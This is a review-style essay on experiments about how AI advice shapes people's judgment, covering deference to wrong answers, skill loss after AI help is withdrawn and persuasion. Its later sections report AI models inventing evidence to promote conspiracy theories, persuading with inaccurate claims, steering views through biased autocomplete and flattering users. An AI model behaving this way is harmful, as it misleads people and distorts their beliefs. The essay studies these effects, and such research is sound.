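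Many everyday questions resemble the condition without feedback. The tenant will learn whether the assistant was right about her deposit only if the landlord contests her letter, and even then the landlord may be the one who is wrong.

Experiment 3 also compared conversations with a bare statement of the answer. People had already chosen an answer and were on average 95% sure of it. They switched after 42% of conversations but only 17% of bare statements. If the mere presence of an answer stopped people from thinking, the bare statement should have had more effect than it did. But because these people had already made up their minds, the comparison is better evidence of how well an AI can argue people out of a belief than of whether they would have formed a belief of their own with the AI present.

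In Experiment 4, some participants got advice from another person instead of an AI. Everyone received feedback. Participants weren't told whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those with an AI recognised it. People ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. This gap was present from the first conversation, which suggests that trust in AI starts high and falls with evidence of error, instead of building gradually.

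The AI and human advisers argued differently, so this comparison does not test whether people defer to an AI because it is an AI. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for human advisers. When assigned the correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The prediction that people would defer equally to a human who gave the same answers with the same confidence remains untested.

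### Who resists wrong answers

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test, and those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, did better when the AI was wrong. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

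Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, confidence helped only people whose original answer was right. When people were 50% sure of their answer, an AI arguing for a true answer had almost no advantage over one arguing for a false answer. When they were 90% sure, the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because those who were right became hard to persuade. But 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and people tend to consult an AI about things they are unsure of.

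### Were people deferring sensibly?

A sceptic can accept these results but deny that they show a failure of judgment, because participants met what looked like an ordinary AI assistant, and such assistants are very good at these problems. *Code Owns the Simulation* reports that, on 150 questions like the bat-and-ball problem, people were right 38% of the time and ChatGPT-4 96%.

*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) takes those figures from Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) and adds a score of 99% for its own system, Jev, which chose among four options. On such problems, a person who copies the AI's answer without checking will nearly always be right, unless a researcher has set the assistant to give wrong answers.

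Shaw and Nave accept much of this. Nave says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". Deferring to an expert is normally reasonable, and an account of the research by Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Shaw describing AI as "an expert across all sorts of different domains".

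Whether relying on an AI is sensible depends on what the person has reason to believe about it. Marcoccia and colleagues reply that relying on their AI cannot have been sensible delegation because it was almost always wrong, but their participants had no reason to think it was unusually bad. They never saw the model's name, and nobody told them which answers were right. The payment rule favours answering above a 50% chance of being right, so someone who believed the AI was right three-quarters of the time should have stopped saying "I don't know". That person would also have reported confidence of about 75, close to the 73.5 that participants with stakes reported.

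Feedback is a better test because it gives people evidence of the AI's errors. Shaw and Nave argue that if people deferred only because they thought the AI was accurate, feedback should have weakened their deference. It did, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. But six problems may be too few to overturn a reasonable belief. Suppose someone initially thinks an assistant is right 80% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten observed answers, eight of them right. Bayesian updating adds new answers to that tally, so after three right answers and three wrong ones the estimate is still 69% (11 / 16). That is higher than the 64.2% that people with pay and feedback scored on their own.

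People's trust in the always-wrong assistant in Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues is harder to justify. After seeing it fail four times out of four, people rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% switched to its answer on the last question, which they were very unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. By the same calculation, someone who at first expected the assistant to be right 80% of the time would now expect 57% (8 / 14), which is still better than a coin toss. If the starting belief had only half that weight, the estimate would be 44% (4 / 9), and the person should have rejected the advice. So even here, whether people were too trusting depends on how firmly they should have believed in the assistant at first.

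The objection therefore rebuts the claim that these people were foolish to follow the AI, but it doesn't show that they kept deliberating. Even if they had good reasons to stop, some people in Study 1 still lost a correct answer by following the assistant when it was wrong. To find out whether people defer too much, researchers would have to tell them how often the AI is wrong and make checking clearly worth the effort, and none of these experiments did both.

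### How far the results carry over

The error rates in these experiments are far higher than in ordinary use, where the harm could be much smaller. If people behaved as they did in Study 1 by Shaw and Nave but the assistant was right 96% of the time, its correct answers would raise average accuracy by about 24 percentage points and its errors would lower it by about 0.6. But rare errors may be harder to catch, since people who seldom see one have little reason to look for them. In Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that had been right four times out of four persuaded 96% of people when it then argued for a false answer, compared with 71% for an assistant that had been right half the time. Those groups had only 24 and 21 people, however, and none of these experiments followed people through a long run of right answers with an occasional error.

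The choice of model matters in a similar way. Marcoccia and colleagues used Step 3.5 Flash because it was easy to build into their survey. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often correct on the others. A weak model can still be used to study how people react to a wrong answer, since its recorded errors look much like errors from other sources. But using one makes the experiments a poor guide to how often people will be misled. If the model were usually right, a fall in "I don't know" answers could be an improvement.

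Participants also had little to gain from answering correctly. Apart from the lottery, a correct answer earned 10 or 20 cents at most, and Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy. At 20 cents, a check that raises the chance of being right from 69% to 90% is worth about four cents, which may not justify even a minute's effort. Someone deciding about a medical treatment or a $1,000 deposit has much more reason to check. In both sets of experiments that introduced payment, people became more careful, so the unpaid results probably exaggerate how readily people accept errors when the outcome matters to them.

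Anyone can check a bat-and-ball answer by adding two numbers, so accepting a wrong one suggests that the person did not look closely, but few real questions are designed to tempt people into a mistake. Questions about film details are more like the factual questions people ask every day, but participants could check the answers only by searching elsewhere, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they did. Wrong answers misled people in both settings, so the finding is less likely to depend on the weaknesses of either. Neither kind of question requires people to weigh competing considerations, as deciding whether to change jobs does.

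No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of Shaw and Nave's experiments. The evidence that these findings are reliable comes mostly from the original teams. Shaw and Nave found the same pattern in all three of their studies and in a small additional online sample. Marcoccia and colleagues reproduced their own first result in Study 1b, and Jones and colleagues reproduced the effect of feedback in Experiment 3. Published criticism has focused on what the results mean, especially whether surrender differs from ordinary deference, and has not challenged the finding that people often adopt an AI's wrong answers.

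## Experiments that take the AI away

Planted errors can expose copying, but they don't measure what people lose by copying correct answers. To measure that loss, researchers have one group work with an AI and another work alone, then give both groups the same test without the AI. If the AI group does worse, the AI's help kept its members from gaining something that the others gained by working alone.

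People who used the AI may score lower once it is taken away because they missed practice, not because they lost an ability they already had. Suppose two groups can each solve 60% of a set of problems. One group practices for 15 minutes and improves to 75%. The other copies the AI's answers, gets no practice and stays at 60%. The test then shows a 15-point gap, although neither group has become worse.

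### Fractions and reading passages

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In Experiment 1, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 had already been given each problem and its solution, so people could get the result just by typing "answer?". The sidebar disappeared for the last three problems, which served as the test. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

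| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in Experiment 1 is unreliable because exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people in the AI group could solve three by copying. If all the excluded people would have solved none of the test problems, both full groups would have averaged about 55%, and there would be no gap. That assumption is extreme, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

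Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and designed Experiment 2 to remove it. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and participants were excluded based only on these problems and the attention check. The exclusion rates were almost equal, at 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The control group also got a sidebar, which contained worked solutions that everyone had already seen and was removed before the test.

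With these changes, the gap shrank to six points, or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people, but it was still statistically significant. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the gap was seven points. The difference in skipping was no longer significant, so for fractions, the evidence that AI makes people give up sooner comes mainly from the flawed experiment.

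The test also slightly favoured the control group. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems had appeared earlier in the session, when the control group had to work it out and the AI group could ask for the answer.

Experiment 3 used questions about pairs of short texts, five with the AI and three without. On the three without it, the AI group's solve rate was 13 points lower, and the group skipped more questions. The skipping result is based on only roughly 20 skipped questions in one group and two or three in the other, and answers given within five seconds counted as skips. Missed practice is a less plausible explanation for the gap in correct answers here than for the gap on the fractions questions, because five practice questions probably do little for an adult's reading.

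### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The losses were concentrated among those who had mostly asked for answers.

| Group | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Said they did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
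| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not necessarily causal, so it doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The four groups did about equally well on the pretest, which shows that they could all handle easy fractions, but not that they were equally willing to work through hard ones.

The 37 people who didn't use the AI show how much this kind of self-selection can matter. Most of them never messaged the assistant, so their session was much like the control group's, yet they scored 12 points higher, presumably because of the sort of people they were. That gap is as large as the shortfall of the people who asked for answers.

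Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that such experiments randomly assign access to an AI, but not how much of the thinking people do themselves.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test. Its 704 participants practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave full answers only on request. Between problems, a random half of those with the assistant saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skills. The feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer and raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by about half. Awarding more points for solving problems with less help changed neither outcome.

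This supports the idea that asking for answers causes the damage, but doesn't prove it. The feedback also prompted people to reflect on whether they understood the method, which could have helped them even if they had kept asking for answers.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new, unlike fractions, which most adults learned at school. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with instructions and web search. Half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. All the participants then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

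The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, and finished only slightly faster. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports averages of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some people spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's better scores to the errors it ran into. The median programmer hit three errors without AI and one with it. The gap in quiz scores was also widest on the debugging questions, as one would expect if people learn to fix bugs by fixing them. However, this breakdown was exploratory and not preregistered.

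They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern of use | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
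| Started with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%, so they account for the whole gap between the AI group and the programmers without AI. The two halves seem to differ in whether people tried to understand the code, since those who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

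But the groups are tiny, and people again chose how to use the AI. The lowest-scoring group was also by far the slowest, which suggests that some of its members turned to the AI because they were already struggling.

The programmers also had little reason to learn Trio. They earned a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as possible. Someone who expected to use the library at work the next day might have read the AI's code more carefully.

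One strength of Shen and Tamkin's study is that they checked whether the control group worked alone. In their first pilot, 35% of that group used AI anyway, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help, but relied on them to comply. The true effect would be larger than the reported one if people in the control group used AI during practice, and smaller if they used AI more than the AI group did during the test.

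### Brain recordings of essay writers

The withdrawal study with the most press coverage is also among the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. In a fourth session with 18 of the participants, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had used no tools were given it. Only the former ChatGPT users had the AI taken away, so the evidence about withdrawal comes from fewer than 18 people.

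Throughout, the researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) and calculated connectivity, a statistical measure of how closely the signals at pairs of electrodes are related. Connectivity was strongest in people without tools and weakest in people with ChatGPT. People who lost access to ChatGPT in the fourth session had reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting the essays they had just written and felt less ownership of them.

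The results from the first three sessions are not surprising, because composing an essay and directing a chatbot are different activities, and people will struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. In a smaller experiment, *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (Georgiou, 2025) likewise found that people who wrote with ChatGPT reported less mental effort. Neither result shows that the effects last after people stop using the tool.

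Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise several objections to the analysis:

- The sample was too small. By their calculation, a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 separate statistical tests and did not say clearly how they corrected for this. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 significant results even if the tool made no difference.
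- A "significant connection" in the paper is one that was stronger in one group than in another. Counting such connections doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was. In one frequency band, the count was actually higher for ChatGPT users than for people without tools.
- The fourth session reused earlier essay prompts, so familiarity with the topic could explain some of the change.
- The paper reports the fourth session's quoting results in opposite directions in two places.

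Even if the recordings were reliable, it would be unclear what weaker connectivity means. Stanković and colleagues note that it could reflect a shift of attention, a different strategy or lower motivation. The project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* describes the study as preliminary and advises caution about its conclusions. The recordings are some evidence that people engage differently while they write with ChatGPT, but they provide almost no evidence about whether people's thinking suffers afterwards.

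### Experiments that found no loss

Other teams took the AI away and found that people did at least as well as the control group. The largest of these experiments, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose in an email to their boss. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the control group, and those with less education did slightly better (0.17 standard deviations).

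But the follow-up asked about the same case, so people could score well by remembering what the AI had told them. A student who reads a worked solution may remember the answer and still be unable to solve the next problem. Cruces and colleagues therefore describe the follow-up as a check on whether the gains were pure delegation, not as a general test of skill.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a clearer benefit. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who had not, who averaged 56.3%. The students with AI access also reported spending less of their time writing and more reading and searching.

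These students may have gained when Liu's participants lost because they used AI differently. Contractor and Reyes classify only 9% of the AI users as having AI do the work for them, and another 27% as combining that with requests for explanations. In Experiment 2 by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the AI group mainly asked for answers. The tasks made this difference likely, since a fraction problem has a short answer to copy, whereas students who expect a test on gene editing have a reason to ask how it works.

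*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a result between these. Its 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They were randomly assigned either to work without AI or to have the option of giving up a smaller or larger fraction of a point for an AI to reveal where one object belonged. After the AI was taken away, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had been offered help for the smaller fraction took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had help and 87 for the group offered it for the larger fraction.

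According to that paper's abstract, people who requested help did worse afterwards. This compares people who chose to ask with people who didn't, so it has the same weakness as the comparison between answers and hints. The randomized comparison is more reliable, and it suggests a loss of speed but not of accuracy.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored in discs, first with an AI's help and then without. In the unaided games, they averaged only 0.25 more discs per game than people who had never had help, a difference that chance could easily explain. But they rated their unaided performance more highly than the control group rated its own. A withdrawal test can therefore reveal misplaced confidence even when it detects no change in skill.

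### Practice, motivation or the loss of a tool

When people do worse after losing access to an AI, there are at least three possible reasons. They may have missed practice that the control group got. They may be able to do the task but less willing to try. Or they may be annoyed at losing a useful tool, or find unaided work tedious by contrast, in which case the effect should soon wear off. Liu and colleagues propose a shift in people's sense of how long a task should take, which would combine the last two reasons.

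| Reading | Control that would test it | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed practice | A group that spends the session on something unrelated | None of the experiments by Liu and colleagues or Shen and Tamkin |
| Lower motivation | Pay for correct answers on the unaided test | Cruces and colleagues; Contractor and Reyes; Wu and colleagues |
| Annoyance or contrast | A control group that also loses something; a break before the test | Liu and colleagues (a sidebar); Contractor and Reyes (a week's break) |

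Missed practice explains much of the fraction results. In Experiment 2, people who had asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the test than on the pretest. The test was harder, because two of its three problems had several steps, while the pretest had only one-step problems. The control group scored about the same on both, presumably because practice made up for the added difficulty. People who had copied their answers missed that practice, so they would have scored lower even if their ability had not changed.

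A group that spent those ten minutes on a crossword would distinguish the two possibilities. If that group did as badly on the test as the AI group, the AI's only harm would be replacing practice. If it did better, using the AI would also have done harm directly.

Skipping is the most direct sign of lower motivation, but it explains only part of the gap. The AI group also got a larger share of the problems they attempted wrong. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as unsolved, so accuracy on attempted problems can be calculated from their figures. It was about 79% after AI and 83% in the control group in Experiment 2, and about 83% and 90% in Experiment 3. Some of those mistakes could still come from people trying less hard.

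If people are merely unwilling to try, paying them for correct answers should reduce the effect. All three experiments that tied pay to unaided performance found no fall in accuracy, while the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin paid flat fees and found clear falls. This fits the motivational explanation, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and in the kind of help the AI gave. Repeating the fraction experiment with 50 cents for each correct test answer would be a much better test.

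The sidebar in Experiments 2 and 3 rules out the simplest version of the third reading, in which any change to the screen puts people off. It can't rule out annoyance at losing the AI, because three worked examples or some reading tips are a much smaller loss than an assistant that answers everything. The slower puzzle-solving that Wu and colleagues found is a little more informative, since people with expensive help lost the same tool and did not slow down, although they had used it less and so had less to miss.

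### Tests after a week or more

Most of these tests began within minutes of the AI's removal, when annoyance at losing it and the contrast between working with and without it would be strongest. Testing after a delay gives these effects time to fade and also shows whether people retained what they learned.

Contractor and Reyes retested their students about a week later. Those given AI still had an advantage of 3.9 percentage points, down from 7.2, and wrote somewhat better essays without it. Students who had used AI to write for them had submitted better essays in the first session, but that advantage was gone a week later. An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), also found no loss after a week. Beginners who had trained with an AI code generator did slightly better than those who hadn't, though the difference was not significant.

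The study with the longest delay before testing suggests the opposite. Fan describes a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted chatbot use or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Annoyance at losing a tool can hardly last six weeks, so this result is better evidence of weaker learning than any same-day test.

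Even a loss that lasts for weeks may be easy to repair. If people did worse only because they missed a lesson, they should catch up after about as much practice as the control group had. If they had become less willing to persist, they would get less out of that practice. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin retested people after letting them practise alone.

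## Experiments on how people revise their beliefs

People often ask an AI about topics they already have opinions about. The risk that their opinions will then move too far, or for poor reasons, is a bigger danger than missing practice at deliberating. But deliberation is partly meant to change people's minds, so a large change is a sign of harm only if the evidence doesn't support it.

A good change of mind is in proportion to the evidence. It leaves people calibrated, so that about 80% of the things they are 80% sure of are true. They also understand the reasons well enough to explain them and to notice if one turns out to be false. The change outlasts the conversation and holds until new evidence arrives. A change can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, a false belief can last for years, and someone can revise a belief by the right amount because they trust an expert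 whose reasons they don't understand.

### How far an adviser's word should move someone

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for proportion. Suppose the tenant with the scuffed floor thinks there is a 30% chance that scuffs count as ordinary wear. She asks an assistant that is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and it replies that they do. Her new estimate should be

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.63

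The numerator is the chance that scuffs count as wear and the assistant says so. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that scuffs don't count as wear and the assistant mistakenly says they do. If she moves to 90%, she updates too much, treating the assistant as if it were right about 95% of the time, and if she moves only to 35%, she updates too little, treating it as if it were right 56% of the time.

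She might ask again to be safe. If a second adviser with the same record independently reached the same answer, her confidence should rise from 63% to 87%. But the same model will probably repeat its answer even when it is wrong. If it repeats its right answers 98% of the time and its wrong ones 90% of the time, a second "yes" should raise her confidence only to 65%. Someone who feels surer each time they ask the same assistant is mostly counting the same evidence again.

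The calculation assumes that the assistant gives only a verdict. If it also cites a tenancy rule and she reads the rule, she has new evidence and can reasonably shift her view further. The calculation also requires her to know how reliable the assistant is, and Jones and colleagues found that people are poor at judging this when they never learn the right answers. They also note that earlier persuasion studies never varied the AI's accuracy, so researchers can seldom say exactly how far people should have shifted their views. Researchers can more easily check whether people moved towards the truth and whether their confidence was justified.

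### Dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs

The best evidence that AI can improve people's beliefs comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, an AI argued against a theory people believed. This produced unusually large falls in belief, and the effect was still there two months later. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 Americans, designed to find out why it worked.

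Each person described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI restated the theory in one sentence, and the person rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **Study 1:** standard version | 10.9 |
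| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Study 2:** standard version | 14.6 |
| One written message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. If people had mainly deferred to the AI's verdict, this version should have worked almost as well as the others. The verdict therefore probably accounts for no more than about a third of the effect.

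Other results suggest that people weren't simply deferring to the AI. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with fairly low trust moved about 11 points more than a control group. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also cite a 2025 experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs by a similar amount. For conspiracy theories, at least, the arguments seem to matter more than whether people think they come from a machine.

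In Study 2, people's average belief in their theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9. By Bayes' rule, someone who made that move gave the whole conversation only as much weight as one verdict, without reasons, from an adviser who is right 68% of the time. That is too little for a theory that the evidence clearly refutes. People varied a good deal, though, and 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it.

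It is less clear how well people grasped the reasons. Those who changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them, but people can cite good reasons even when something else changed their minds. The experiments could also detect only large differences, so Study 1 could easily have missed a feature that contributed a quarter of the effect.

These people probably deliberated more about their theory than they would have without the AI. The control group discussed topics such as cats and dogs, and few believers ordinarily look up detailed rebuttals. The researchers did not measure deliberation directly, but people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their minds more.

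### The same method in reverse

An AI can use the same kind of conversation to mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of these theories false.

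The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Chance could easily explain the difference in size between these two shifts. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and was 99% sure after a conversation in which GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

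People therefore responded to apparent evidence about equally whether it led them towards the truth or away from it. In the first experiment, they even rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative. They did not weigh the evidence in proportion to its quality, though they may still have made an effort to evaluate it.

Large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. False beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, after a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, people believed the theory about six points less than they had at the start. But the correction came straight after the first conversation, and most people outside an experiment would never receive one.

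Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while conversations against the conspiracy theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The rise was smaller partly because the model sometimes argued against the conspiracy instead. When it did argue in favour, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

In a final experiment, people were asked to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After conversations against the theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised that proportion by at most about nine points, depending on the model, even where private belief had risen by 20 points or more. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe in private, so a change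 in a belief rating need not lead to a change in behaviour.

### What makes AI persuasive

Apparent evidence also drives political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position using one of eight strategies chosen at random.

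Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

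The claims became less accurate as the AI became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points while making about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what made the AI persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model may make more mistakes simply because it makes more claims.

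Twenty-two relevant claims can justify a larger change of mind than five. But an AI that argues for one side selects claims that favour it, so its 22 claims are much weaker evidence than 22 facts chosen at random. Someone who shifts their opinion a little further with each claim, without allowing for this selection, makes much the same mistake as someone who asks the same model again and again. The experiments can't show how many people made this mistake, because they recorded opinions but not how people weighed the claims. Many political questions also have no correct answer to judge a shift against.

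The effects did not all last equally well. About 36% to 42% of the shift produced by GPT-4o remained after a month, whereas the fall in conspiracy belief in the 2024 study barely changed over two months. People may remember a rebuttal of their own reasons for a belief better than arguments about a policy they rarely think about. Conversation also mattered more in politics, where it was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. A single message about a conspiracy theory had about 79% of the effect of a conversation, though it addressed the reasons each believer had given.

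People can be poor judges of arguments made by humans too, so it matters whether AI is unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that one reason is that no human can produce so much information so quickly.

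### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI can also shift opinions without openly arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

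Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues later tested a biased autocomplete tool in two experiments with a total of 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's opinions again moved towards the assistant's position.

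Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* describes two further results that make this effect look different from persuasion by evidence. The suggestions moved opinions more than ready-written arguments did, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. If people had been weighing the suggestions as evidence, they should have discounted them when warned. The researchers think people come to agree with biased views because they have written them out themselves, which psychologists already knew could change attitudes.

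According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and build on the ones the AI presents. They are still thinking, but the AI's suggestions largely determine what they think about. Measuring only their effort would miss this loss, because a writer might examine every suggestion carefully and never think of the objection that would have occurred to her without the AI.

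### Assistants that flatter

AI models tend to agree with or flatter their users, partly because developers train them on people's ratings. This tendency is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 11 models, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, the models said the poster was not at fault 51% of the time on average.

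Two experiments then tested how flattery affects people. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong and read an AI response that either supported or criticised that person's actions. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering AI. All ratings used a seven-point scale.

| Difference with flattering AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
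|---|---|---|
| How far people felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the flattering AI's responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it made them less willing to reconsider. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. This may explain why users were less willing to reconsider, since they had less reason to think about the other person's view.

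Both experiments compared a flattering AI with a non-flattering one, and neither included a group without AI. Part of the difference may therefore be that the non-flattering AI made people more willing to apologise. That would also be an effect on deliberation, but a welcome one. The results for people's own conflicts are also harder to judge, because some participants may have been in the right.

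Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on opinions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises their work as showing that brief conversations with a flattering AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The conversations also led people to rate themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic, and people again preferred the flattering version.

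Someone who knows about the flattery can allow for it. Suppose the tenant writes, "Surely scuffs are ordinary wear?", and the assistant agrees with its users half the time regardless of the facts and is right 80% of the time otherwise. It would agree in 90% of cases where she is right and 60% of cases where she is wrong. Its agreement should raise her confidence from 30% to 39%, not to the 63% that would be justified if it never flattered.

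### How flattery misleads a careful reasoner

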